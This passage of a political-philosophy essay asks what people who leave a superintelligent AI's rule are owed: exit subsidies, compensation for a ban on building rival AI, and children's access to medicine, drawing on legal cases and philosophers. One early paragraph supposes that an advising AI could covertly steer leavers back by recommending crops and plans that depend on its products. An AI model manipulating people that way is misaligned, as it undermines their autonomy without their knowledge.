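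Some risks would be hard to foresee. A treatment might contain clues that a clever chemist could use to make something harmful, or thieves might take a machine from leavers who never meant any harm. An AI that knew far more than people did might be right to hold something back for reasons they could not check. Those who received the sealed version would then have to trust the AI, including those who left because they distrusted it.

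### Advice as a way of being governed

The AI's advice might be the most useful thing leavers could ask for. A farmer who asks it which crops to plant will probably do well to follow the answer, and after fifty good answers she would be foolish to ignore the next one. If everyone in her settlement reasons this way about crops, marriages and laws, they may end up living much as the AI would have ordered them to.

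Advice is still different from a command, because a farmer who is advised not to plant potatoes can plant them anyway without being punished. But an adviser can control people without punishing them. If it wanted leavers to come back, it could recommend crops that needed its fertilizer and a town plan that needed its machines. Each recommendation might be sensible on its own, and the farmer would have no way to notice the pattern.

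Refusing the advice is also dangerous. A settlement that never consulted a superintelligence would presumably make many mistakes that its neighbours avoided, and it could fall into the feedback loop that Amodei fears. Leavers may therefore have to choose between making worse decisions themselves and accepting better ones that they cannot check.

Leavers would do better to ask the AI for a library than to use it as an adviser. The AI could write down what it knows about soil, medicine and engineering, and publish the same text for everyone. The text could still mislead, but the AI couldn't watch each reader's reactions and adjust its argument to her weaknesses. Stayers and leavers could also compare how well the library's advice worked. The library would be useless for a problem nobody had anticipated, such as a new crop disease. Leavers might then ask the AI a narrow question and have their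 own botanists test the answer.

Under the EDPB's opinion, when a company wants data for several purposes, a person should be able to accept some and refuse others. Leavers could likewise decide about each benefit separately. Someone who left because she couldn't bear a machine interpreting her wishes could take the vaccine, buy the solar panels, and never ask the AI a question.

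## Must leaving be subsidized to be a real option?

Even if a governing AI sold its medicine and machines to anyone, without demanding obedience, most people might still be unable to leave. A settlement needs land, buildings and equipment before its first harvest, and a family that gives up its home and income to go there may have nothing left to buy them with. An exit subsidy would give leavers enough resources to make leaving an acceptable option. The obvious candidates to provide it are the stayers, or the AI on their behalf.

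### Leaving with nothing

Canadian courts have had to decide what people may take with them when they leave a community that owns everything in common. The Hutterites are a Christian group, related to the Amish, who farm together in colonies and give up private property. In the 1960s, some members of the Interlake Colony in Manitoba converted to another church, and the colony expelled them. The expelled members asked the courts to declare that they were still members, wind up the colony, and divide its assets equally among everyone (Legault-Laberge, 2019, *La culture juridique des anabaptistes au Canada*).

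In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give converts to another church a share of their Hutterite colony's property. The majority accepted that the colony was a prosperous farm, but held that it was an extension of the church and that its members had never personally owned any of it. The Manitoba Court of Appeal had already ordered the converts to leave permanently and return any colony goods they still had. Justice Pigeon dissented because he saw the colony as a commercial farm and thought a church's rules could not take away a member's freedom to change religion.

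*Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), an income tax case in the Federal Court of Appeal, describes the terms of membership in some other Hutterite colonies. Whatever members owned when they joined, or inherited later, belonged to the colony. They worked without wages in return for food, clothing, lodging, medical care and schooling for their children. The court decided that a member's taxable income was only the value of his keep, because he had no share in the profits. Anyone who left took nothing, so a member could work for forty years on a thriving farm and leave with no savings.

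People under an AI that supplied everything for free could similarly live in great comfort for two centuries without owning anything they could take with them if they left. But Hutterites accept their colony's rules as adults, at baptism, whereas someone born under an AI might never have agreed to any rules.

An earlier Hutterite case had the opposite outcome. Members of two colonies in South Dakota had moved to Alberta, where their pastor settled them all on one piece of land. One of the groups asked for its share of the property so it could live as a separate colony again, and according to Legault-Laberge, the Alberta court agreed. The new colony would also hold everything in common, so the plaintiffs weren't asking for anything for themselves as individuals. An AI that reasoned the same way might give land to a group founding a settlement but nothing to a woman who wanted to live alone.

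### Compensation for a ban

Nozick is an unlikely supporter of exit subsidies, because he thought taxing earnings was on a par with forced labour. But in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he also argued that people who forbid others to take risks may have to pay them. He imagines a region with no state, where most people have hired the same protection company. A few people, whom he calls independents, have not joined and insist on catching and punishing wrongdoers themselves. The company's clients fear that an independent will punish the wrong person.

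Nozick thinks the company may forbid independents to use unreliable methods against its clients, but must compensate them for the disadvantage. The cheapest way to do this is probably to protect them in disputes with those clients and charge no more than they would have spent protecting themselves. Reason's review of the book, *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, summarizes the general principle that people may prohibit a risky act if they compensate those they forbid to do it. The reviewer's example is a machine on someone's own land that will probably work safely but might blow up the neighbourhood.

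Nozick explains the principle with the example of a man with epilepsy who is banned from driving because he might have a seizure. The ban makes other people safer, but he might never have hurt anyone, and he now has to get around without a car. The people who are safer should therefore compensate him, for example by paying for his taxis.

Leavers are in much the same position as Nozick's independents. They have not accepted the AI's rule, but it still forbids them to build a superintelligence of their own. The ban makes stayers safer, but it also takes away leavers' chance to invent the medicine they gave up by leaving. If Nozick's principle of compensation applies, stayers owe leavers something for that loss, even if the ban is entirely justified.

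The principle may not apply. In one version, Nozick limited it to activities that nearly everyone does and that matter a great deal in people's lives. He wanted to include driving but exclude Russian roulette played on unwilling people and unusually dangerous ways of manufacturing things. Building a superintelligence sounds like dangerous manufacturing, but Nozick admitted that this version depends heavily on how we describe an action. Few people build superintelligences, but every stayer benefits from one that somebody built, presumably at some risk to everyone else. Stayers would be favoring themselves if they called that risk unusual only when others wanted to take it.

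Even if Nozick's principle applies, it covers only the loss the ban causes. Suppose leavers would have needed thirty years to build a superintelligence, with a 10 percent chance that it killed them all. On Bostrom's figures and without discounting, permission to try would raise a leaver's life expectancy from 40 years to about 616. The ban therefore accounts for about 576 of the 1,360 years she gives up by leaving, or about 2 of 14 discounted years at a discount rate of 3 percent. The principle would not require stayers to compensate her for the rest, which she would have lost even without a ban.

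Individualist anarchists object instead that if the independents have a right to enforce justice, nobody may take it away, even with compensation. This seems right about many rights, but it would be hard to accept here because it would let a small group risk the lives of everyone on Earth. Compensation prevents stayers from making themselves safer at the leavers' expense, but it doesn't mean that the leavers have agreed to the ban.

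### The power to say no

A second argument for a subsidy would apply even if the AI banned nothing. In *Freedom as the Power to Say No* (2013), the philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that people who can meet their basic needs only by working for someone else are effectively forced labourers. He thinks freedom includes the power to refuse. *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, a short summary of his theory from Georgetown University in Qatar, defines this power as "the power to have or refuse active cooperation with other willing people".

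People lack the power to refuse to cooperate if others own everything they need to live. Widerquist's remedy is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no work requirement. The payment has to be unconditional, because people who must take a job or accept an AI's rule to receive it cannot refuse to cooperate with the employer or the AI.

This suggests paying the same income to everyone, wherever they live, instead of a special grant to leavers. A stayer could then save towards leaving without telling anyone, and nobody would have to convince an official that she sincerely objected to the AI. People who were unsure could also try living in a settlement for a year without first deciding whether to leave for good.

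A basic income gives people the power to refuse only if they can buy what they need. It would therefore help a healthy woman who needs food and seed more than a man who needs a drug that the AI supplies only on its own terms.

### Paying to escape arbitrary power

Widerquist's argument is about meeting basic needs, but a person whose needs are met can still be under someone else's power. Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017) starts from republicanism, a school of political thought that sees freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power. Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender, holds that one person has such power over another if he can interfere in some of her choices at will and with impunity, even if he is a kind master who never does.

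For Pettit, interference is not arbitrary if it follows the interests and ideas of the person it affects. His example is a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. If he asks for it an hour later and she refuses, she is acting as his agent. Taylor emphasizes that her refusal is not arbitrary because the man avowed his interest when he gave the instruction. An AI following CEV might keep the key even if he had never mentioned his drinking, because a wiser version of him would have asked it to. By Pettit's standard, that looks like arbitrary power, even though the AI may well be right that he shouldn't drink.

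Taylor thinks republicans have relied too much on votes, courts and protests to control the powerful, and should make it easier for people to leave those who have power over them. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is not absolutely dependent on any one of them. Similarly, the man with the drinks cupboard would have less to fear from the friend who kept the key if he could easily hire somebody else to keep it.

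*Exit Left* therefore argues that an activist government should pay for exits from bad marriages, jobs and places of residence, and increase competition among the alternatives, while accepting that this would take a lot of redistribution. Competition matters if an AI governs, because travel money is of little use to a person with nowhere to go. Some of the subsidy should probably go to founding several different settlements before anyone moves, so that those who leave do not all depend on the same council or the same doctor.

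A governing AI has no higher authority over it that could pay for people to leave, so they would have to ask for help from the ruler they were trying to escape. By contrast, when a woman leaves a violent husband, a government can fund the refuge, so she does not have to ask him for the money.

### Is wanting to leave an expensive taste?

A stayer may reply that leavers are free to have the AI's medicine and wealth, and that they choose to refuse both. If so, leavers resemble people with expensive tastes. In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of Louis, who deliberately cultivates refined tastes and then needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied. Dworkin denied that others should give Louis the extra money, because he would then be taking more than a fair share of society's resources.

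Dworkin thought it mattered little whether people had chosen their tastes, as long as they identified with them. He made an exception for cravings that people wish they did not have, which he treated more like a disability. Most leavers would reject the suggestion that their convictions are cravings of this kind, so they would not qualify for compensation under this exception.

G. A. Cohen disagreed in a 1989 paper. In one of his examples, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul could go fishing, but he hates it and can't help hating it. Cohen thought an egalitarian should subsidize Paul's photography, since it is bad luck that what he enjoys is expensive. By the same reasoning, a woman raised in a faith that forbids obedience to machines has had bad luck if keeping her faith now means losing centuries of life.

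Cohen added that he would not compensate people for a disadvantage they would choose to suffer. This limit divides leavers into two groups. A man who thinks people should grow old and die at eighty does not need compensation for dying at that age. His neighbour, who would love the rejuvenation treatment but can't bear the AI's rule, has lost something she wanted.

Dworkin's view is more favorable to leavers than it first appears. He illustrated fair shares with shipwrecked people who divide an island's resources by auction. Everyone bids with the same number of clamshells, and anyone can ask the auctioneer to sell part of a lot separately. A taste is expensive in this auction because other people want the same scarce things. But the AI's medicine may cost almost nothing to copy, and the only reason a leaver can't have it is that it is bundled with the AI's rule. Her request for the medicine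 alone is like a bidder's request to split a lot.

Some of what leavers want is expensive, such as a full hospital for a settlement of ten thousand people. If stayers share one hospital among half a million, Dworkin would probably expect the leavers to pay for the extra doctors and machines. But they would pay out of the equal share of resources that his auction gives everyone. His argument therefore counts against giving leavers more than stayers have, but it does not justify sending them away with nothing.

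### The cost to stayers

Stayers may object to subsidizing a way of life they think foolish. The strength of this objection depends on where the AI's wealth comes from. If machines produce everything, a person's departure does not reduce output, and fewer people share it. If one person in ten leaves with nothing, each stayer becomes about 11 percent richer. Paying the leavers an equal share would only return the stayers to what they had before anyone left.

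If stayers' work produces half the wealth, they have a much stronger objection to giving that half away, and a leaver's claim to an equal share might cover only the half that machines produce. Nozick's compensation is easier to defend to taxpayers than either share because it buys them safety. Someone who wants the ban but refuses to compensate the people it burdens is a bit like a driver who wants people with epilepsy kept off the road but won't help pay for their taxis.

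A large payment could also attract people who do not object to the AI. If every leaver received ten years' income on departure, some would take the money, leave for a month and come home. The AI could ask them to repay it when they return, but that would trap people who had spent it on a failed farm. Monthly payments would avoid the problem, and so would an unconditional income, since nobody would gain by moving.

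### Living on the AI's money

A settlement that lives on monthly payments has not fully left, because the AI can stop paying or threaten to. *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, a review of Widerquist's book by the Basic Income Earth Network, similarly describes a person without enough property as dependent on owners, whether she lives on wages, state benefits or something else.

Some small states already depend on money from a more powerful country. The Marshall Islands and Micronesia have their own governments and seats at the United Nations, but they receive large payments from the United States, which has the right to keep other countries' armed forces out of their territory. In 2003 the governments agreed on trust funds that were supposed to replace yearly American grants after 2023. The funds looked unlikely to be large enough, and in 2024 Congress approved another twenty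 years of payments. The islands are still independent, but they would find it hard to quarrel seriously with the United States while they rely on its money.

One answer is to give leavers property instead of an allowance. Taking back a million acres and a working power station outside the AI's borders is much harder than withholding next month's payment. A lump sum in a bank that the AI controls would be little better than an allowance, since the AI could freeze the account.

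But leavers who take a fixed sum give up any claim on later growth. Suppose average income among stayers grows by 20 percent a year, the rate in Amodei's dream scenario, and a leaver receives one year's income on departure. After ten years, that sum is worth 16 percent of a year's income inside, and after twenty, less than 3 percent. If she invests it at 5 percent a year and spends nothing, it is worth only 26 percent after ten years. A fixed share of the AI's output would keep pace, but she would have to trust the AI to go on paying it.

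If prices outside are stable, the fixed sum buys the leaver as much seed and timber as before. But it buys much less of the stayers' time, because a surgeon who earns six times as much at home will expect about six times the fee to spend a month in the settlement.

### Three sizes of subsidy

How much this matters depends on whether the subsidy is meant to restore the life people had before the AI, secure an acceptable life, or give leavers an equal share of the wealth. To compare these purposes, suppose average income is 100 when the AI takes power and an acceptable life for a healthy adult costs 60. Income inside again grows by 20 percent a year, and leavers earn nothing.

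| Standard | Yearly payment at the start | Yearly payment after ten years | As a share of income inside after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life before the AI | 100 | 100 | 16% |
| An acceptable life | 60 | 60 | 10% |
| An equal share | 100 | 619 | 100% |

If people who left could return to the life they had before the AI, refusing its proposal would make them no worse off than they were then, so the proposal would not be a threat by that baseline. But people had very different lives before the AI. Restoring each person's own former life would give a Danish dentist far more than a farmer from Malawi, while giving everyone the average would leave the dentist poorer and the farmer richer than they were.

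The acceptable-life standard treats the dentist and the farmer alike, and it fits Olsaretti's account of voluntary choice. It costs the least of the three when the person leaving is healthy, but it could cost the most when that person has kidney failure and needs far more than 60. The payment will also have to rise if the standard of an acceptable life rises with what people could have.

An equal share, which gives people the same income inside and outside, makes leaving bearable. It also means that nobody has to stay for the money, so staying is better evidence of what people think of the AI's rule. An equal share fits Dworkin's auction and, on the generous reading, Otsuka's requirement of a fair share. But it is hardest to justify to stayers who work, and it depends most on the AI's continued cooperation.

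Leavers would depend less on the AI if they received enough land, equipment and stored supplies at the start to support an acceptable life without further help, plus a continuing share of the AI's output. If the AI stopped paying the share, they would become poorer but could still feed themselves, so it would be safer for them to argue with it.

### What money cannot replace

If no one will sell a leaver the rejuvenation treatment, doubling her income won't give her the extra century of life it would have provided. People accept extra pay for slightly riskier jobs, so money can make up for a small chance of dying. It's much less plausible that any sum could make up for dying next year, especially as she would have only a year to spend it. Compensating leavers for lost medicine therefore requires providing the medicine itself.

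Even with enough money, leavers also cannot buy things that no one makes anymore. Suppose ten thousand wealthy leavers want the ordinary hospital equipment of 2026, but the last company to make it closed fifty years ago because the AI's machines were better. They would have to rebuild a factory, restore its supply chain, and train people from old manuals. American nuclear laboratories had this problem in the 2000s, when they needed a material code-named Fogbank, last made in the 1980s. They had kept few records and almost everyone who knew the process had left, so making it again took years and tens of millions of dollars.

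A subsidy that begins when someone leaves may therefore come too late. While the old factories still exist, the AI could pay some of them to stay open, much as governments keep reserve capacity for making vaccines. This would look wasteful for decades, and perhaps nobody would leave. It would also help people still deciding whether to leave, because they could see that the equipment existed.

A settlement also needs enough people with different skills, and each may be willing to go only if the others do. The AI could let them sign conditional pledges, such as a promise to move if a thousand others do, including three doctors. These pledges would cost almost nothing and could help some leavers more than a larger grant would.

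### Plans for sharing AI wealth

People have begun to propose ways to share the wealth that AI creates, though not with leavers in mind. In a podcast interview in July 2025, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, suggested giving everyone on Earth an equal allotment of tokens, the units in which AI companies measure what their models read and write. People could use, sell or pool their tokens. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included national wealth funds with stakes in AI. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth.

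These proposals don't require anyone to accept rule by an AI or to use AI services, but Altman's version would pay people in tokens for those services. Someone who refused on principle to use an AI would have to sell her tokens, which might be worth little if computing became very cheap. A wealth fund that paid cash would suit her better.

The two wealth funds depend on belonging to a country, which may be a bigger obstacle for leavers. Alaska, for example, has since 1982 paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Applicants must have lived in the state for all of the previous year and intend to stay indefinitely, so a person who moves away for good loses the money. Alaska's original plan, which the United States Supreme Court struck down in 1982, offered residents more for each year they had lived there since 1959.

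Alaska did not design its resident dividend to keep people in the state, and at about a thousand dollars a year it probably keeps very few. An AI dividend on the same terms could be worth many times a person's wages. That would make it a large payment for staying, and it would grow with the AI's economy. If the people designing such a fund want to protect a right to leave, they should let people keep the dividend when they leave. They should do this before the sums become large, because by then many stayers will be used to dividing the leavers' shares.

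## May parents leave on behalf of their children?

An exit subsidy can make leaving affordable for a family, but it doesn't settle whether parents may take their children with them. An adult who leaves a governing AI may give up centuries of life for a conviction, and other people can respect that because the life is her own. Her six-year-old son gives up just as much but has no such conviction. A daughter born later in the settlement didn't choose to leave either, because she has never lived anywhere else.

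Parents who stay also decide for their children. They choose who will govern their children without the children's consent, and perhaps what the AI does to the children's bodies. Children are therefore a hard case for both groups, though only the children of those who leave risk dying of something the AI could have cured.

### An open future

Feinberg gave the best-known account of what adults owe such a child in his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*. Some rights, such as the right to choose a religion, are useful only to people who can make their own decisions. Feinberg thought adults must protect these rights for a child until she grows up, and that an adult could violate them before she was able to use them. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, quotes his example of a baby who cannot yet walk. Anyone who cut off her legs would violate her right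 to walk down the pavement, years before she could have used it. By the same reasoning, parents who made it impossible for their daughter ever to receive the AI's medicine would be making a decision that should be hers.

It is hard to say how open a child's future has to be. Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible. Millum objects that this standard would condemn ordinary parents. In one of his examples, a sect admits only people baptized as infants, and a father declines a free baptism for his baby. In another, a mother takes a good job in a city where her son's new school has no music lessons. Each parent closes off an option permanently or nearly so, but neither seems to wrong the child.

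Growing up under a governing AI also closes off options. A boy who has asked the AI about everything since he could talk may never learn to run a farm, or to make a hard decision without help. If the AI improved his memory when he was five, he can't later choose to have grown up without the improvement.

Millum finds it more plausible that children have a right to a reasonable range of options, but he argues that Feinberg provides no way to work out what belongs in that range. A supporter of the AI would include a thousand-year life, and a leaver might include a childhood among people who share a faith. Appealing to the right to an open future can't settle their disagreement without a further argument about what matters in a life.

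How much children would lose by growing up outside depends largely on whether they can join the AI's society later. In rich countries today, fewer than one child in 100 dies before the age of 18, and worldwide about one in 20 does. Suppose a settlement's children die at one of these rates, the AI could have saved nearly all of them, and anyone may join its society at 18. On Bostrom's undiscounted figures, a young woman who joins then still has about 1,400 years ahead of her. Children who grow up outside would therefore lose, on average, up to 5 percent of the life they could have had. If they could never join, they would lose about 95 percent.

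Nearly all of the smaller loss falls on the few children who die, so the most urgent question is what happens when a child becomes seriously ill. The calculation would change if rejuvenation had to begin before puberty to work, because parents would then be deciding for the child's whole life.

### Leaving school for the farm

American courts have let parents close off some of their children's options but not others. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but three fathers from Amish communities kept their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after eighth grade. A county court fined each father $5. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could not make the fathers comply.

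The majority relied on expert testimony that high school would draw Amish teenagers away just as they were preparing for adult baptism, and that it would eventually destroy the community. Families would have to assimilate or move somewhere more tolerant. By comparison, the state wanted only one or two more years of school, and the children were still learning farm and household work at home. Wisconsin argued that those who later left the Amish would be poorly prepared, but the majority called this speculative and expected people with their skills and work habits to find jobs.

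Someone who joined the AI's society at 18 might not need a job if machines did the work. She would still need to know that she could join, and to read and reason well enough to judge what she was joining. Justice White, who agreed with the majority, said *Yoder* would have been a very different case if the Amish had refused all schooling. He thought some of their children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers.

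Many parents who leave could not rely on Wisconsin v. Yoder. The majority said that Thoreau's retreat to Walden Pond was philosophical and personal rather than religious, so it would not have earned him the protection the Amish received. Parents who left because they thought the AI politically illegitimate would lack that protection for the same reason.

Justice Douglas dissented in part because he thought the majority had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and overlooked the children's. Frieda Yoder had testified that she left school because of her own religion, so Douglas agreed that her father should win. But nobody had asked the other two children, and he wanted new hearings to find out what they thought. A child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, he wrote, and would have to break with Amish tradition to do it. He added that asking every school-age Amish child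 in Wisconsin was feasible, since a 1968 survey had counted only 256.

Finding out what leavers' children want would be harder if the AI asked them, because it could probably persuade a 14-year-old of almost anything. A human interviewer who met the child away from her parents would be safer.

Rothschild (2025), in *The Right to Exit Religion*, argues that *Yoder* was about children's futures. On his reading, the state may accommodate a closed religious community only if leaving is not prohibitively hard for its members. He contrasts this with New York, which has long tolerated Hasidic Jewish schools that deny many children, especially boys, a basic secular education. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (June 2025), the Supreme Court declared that *Yoder* states a general principle and is not a special exception for the Amish. Rothschild complains that the Court revived the parents' rights but left out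 the child's right to leave.

His principle is attractive, but the majority in *Yoder* may not have gone as far as he suggests. It did consider how children who left would manage, but it said its decision did not depend on the children's religious interests. It also declined to say what should happen if a child wanted to attend high school against her parents' wishes.

### Refusing medicine

Courts have been much less willing to defer to parents when a child's life is in danger. They often cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), although nobody in that case was ill. Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, had broken child labour law by letting her nine-year-old niece offer religious magazines on a street corner. The majority upheld her conviction, writing that parents may become martyrs themselves but may not "make martyrs of their children" before the children are old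 enough to choose. It also said that religious freedom doesn't include the liberty to expose a child to ill health or death.

Justice Murphy dissented because the state had not shown that preaching beside her aunt put Betty in any serious danger. His objection has little force when a child's life is in danger. In 1952, the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a court-ordered transfusion for Cheryl Labrenz, a newborn whose red blood cells were breaking down and whose parents were Jehovah's Witnesses. A judge had appointed a guardian to consent to the treatment, and Cheryl went home to her parents once she recovered. In 1968, the U.S. Supreme Court cited *Prince* when it affirmed a decision that let judges in Washington State order transfusions in such cases.

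*Yoder* and *Prince* are fairly easy to reconcile. The *Yoder* majority accepted that the state may overrule parents who endanger a child's health or safety, and found no such danger in leaving school at 14. A child who leaves school can return at 20, but a child who needs a transfusion can't wait until adulthood to get one.

*Child Fatalities From Religion-Motivated Medical Neglect*, a 1998 paper by the paediatrician Seth Asser and the campaigner Rita Swan, shows that children can die of treatable conditions when their parents have the final say. Asser and Swan collected reports of American children who died between 1975 and 1995 after their parents relied on religious rituals instead of medical care, and kept the 172 cases with enough documentation to establish the cause of death. For 140 of these children, or 81 percent, the usual survival rate with treatment was above 90 percent. For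 another 18, it was above 50 percent.

The study cannot show how dangerous such groups are in general, because Asser and Swan found the cases through referrals and record searches, and did not know how many children the groups had. They probably missed some deaths. Swan also had a personal stake. Her son had died of meningitis after she relied on Christian Science healers, and she campaigned to change the law. But most of the children died of conditions that doctors knew how to treat, so her involvement seems unlikely to explain the main result.

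The law has since changed unevenly. From 1974 to 1983, federal rules pushed states to add exemptions to their child-neglect laws for parents who relied on prayer, and many states kept them afterwards. Oregon removed spiritual healing as a defence to homicide charges in 2011, after several deaths in one church. In 2013, Wisconsin's highest court upheld the homicide convictions of parents who had prayed while their 11-year-old daughter died of untreated diabetes. In 2016, the Pew Research Center still counted 34 states with religious exemptions in their civil child-abuse laws. Idaho's legislature has repeatedly declined to repeal its exemptions.

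None of this means leaving with a healthy child is neglect. Parents are allowed to move from Tokyo to a remote village with a poor hospital, even though the move slightly raises their children's risk of dying. Courts usually step in when a particular child is seriously ill and her parents refuse effective treatment. A leaver who takes her healthy son to a settlement is like the family that moves to the village. If he gets leukaemia and she turns away the doctor, she is much more like the parents in the transfusion cases.

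### When the family disagrees

Douglas wanted courts to listen to mature children, but Betty's wish to preach did not decide her case. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that Feinberg's trustee protects a child's future partly from her own choices. This suggests giving more weight to a child's wishes when they keep her options open. A 14-year-old who asks to stay with her aunt near the AI's hospitals can still join her parents in the settlement later, but if she refuses a cure for a fatal disease, she will soon lose the chance to change her mind.

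Courts have disagreed about teenagers who refuse treatment. In 1989, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a 17-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia could refuse transfusions if she was mature enough. The following year, an English court overruled a 15-year-old boy in much the same situation. His decision hadn't changed when he turned 18, and as an adult he refused further transfusions and died.

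Parents may also disagree with each other. Rothschild describes New York courts that gave custody to the parent who remained Hasidic and ordered that the children stay in Hasidic schools. Some courts told the parent who had left to follow the school's religious rules at home. If courts under an AI favoured whichever parent kept the child's life unchanged, a parent who wanted to leave would usually lose custody to one who stayed. The AI should not decide such cases, since it would be judging a dispute about its own rule.

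### A year to look around

Even if every child survives to 18, a right to leave is worth little to someone who can't realistically use it, as Okin argued about women in strict communities. The Amish custom of *rumspringa* addresses part of this problem. *Consenting Adults?* (Mazie 2005) describes it as a period beginning at 16 when the church releases young people from its rules for a year or more. They may try cars, alcohol and rock music before deciding whether to be baptized. Because staying at home is never enough to make them members, their consent is express rather than tacit in Locke's sense.

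Researchers commonly estimate that about 85 percent of Amish young people now join the church. The figure is hard to interpret because most of them live with their parents during *rumspringa*, spend their free time with other Amish teenagers, and left school at about 14. They get more experience of parties in the outside world than of careers there. But it helps them that they choose before baptism, because the Amish shun people who leave after baptism and generally don't shun those who never joined.

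Mazie thinks that people who oppose interfering with such groups underestimate what a meaningful right to leave requires, and that people who want to reform them underestimate how much interference providing it would take. He concludes that the ability to leave is a deeply flawed test of whether a liberal state should accommodate a group.

A settlement could let each 18-year-old spend a year in the AI's society, with somewhere to live and a promise that she may come home. This would be a better trial than *rumspringa* if she could study or work there and had no irreversible treatment. But a superintelligence could design a year so enjoyable that hardly anyone went home. Lodging with an ordinary family would give her a fairer idea of life there than an official programme. The stayers' children could spend a year in a settlement too, since they have no more experience of the alternative than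 she does.

*Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* argues that policy should give people who leave a group ways into the wider society, and should target adults instead of children. This would spare leavers a good deal of supervision, because the AI could help their children at 18 without inspecting every lesson before then, but it wouldn't help a child who died before reaching that age.

### Three possible rules

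A governing AI could forbid parents to leave with children, let families leave but guarantee medicine for minors, or leave everything to the parents.

| Rule | Parents' right to leave | Children who fall seriously ill | The settlement's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaving with children | Parents must wait or go without them | The AI treats them | Depends on adult recruits if the rule covers children born outside |
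| Guaranteed medicine for minors | Families may go but must admit doctors | Doctors treat them, even if parents refuse | Depends on how many young adults remain |
| Full parental discretion | Families may go without conditions | Doctors treat them only if parents agree | Most secure, because parents can also hide the alternatives |

If parents could not take their children, most would not go. A woman who has children at 28 and 35 would have to wait until she was 53, when the younger turned 18. With rejuvenation, 25 years might be a small part of her life, but she would spend them under a rule she rejects, and her children might not want to follow her when she left. The AI could also use the restriction to keep people without closing a border.

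The rule becomes even harsher if it covers children born outside, because the AI would have to take them from their parents. The 1948 Genocide Convention counts forcibly transferring a group's children to another group as genocide when the aim is to destroy the group. The AI might mean only to save lives, but a settlement without children would last only as long as adults kept joining it. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful.

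Giving parents full discretion best protects them and the settlement, but some children would die of illnesses that a nurse could treat with an existing cure. Such discretion is also hard to defend as a form of exit, since parents would be using their own right to leave to deny their children any chance of having that right.

Guaranteed medicine seems the best of the three, because the AI can supply treatment without governing the people who receive it. The transfusion cases offer a model, since the court authorizes one treatment for one child and then sends her home. The guarantee would exclude rejuvenation, because a healthy ten-year-old doesn't need it and can ask for it at 18. Parents who think people should grow old could therefore accept most of the rule.

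Some leavers would still find the guarantee intolerable, particularly if they believed that the AI's medicine defiled the body. They would also have reason to worry that the guarantee might grow. If children inside had memories three times as good, the AI's doctors might start to call an ordinary memory a disability. The settlement would need a fixed list of medical conditions that could be changed only with the settlement's agreement, and human judges to hear disputes. It would also have to let someone check on the children, because doctors can't treat illnesses that parents hide.

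Under this rule, the settlement's survival would depend on how many of its grown children stayed. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. If 85 percent of a settlement's young people stayed, it would need about 2.5, and if half stayed, 4.2. If nine in ten left for the AI's medicine, it would need 21, so it would shrink unless enough adults arrived from inside.

The *Yoder* majority gave a lot of weight to the survival of the Amish community, and a leaver might ask for the same consideration for their settlement. But the Amish wanted the state to stop pulling their teenagers away. If young people leave a settlement as adults, after a fair look at both societies, the settlement has lost them as many churches lose young members, and their parents can't claim that the AI took them.
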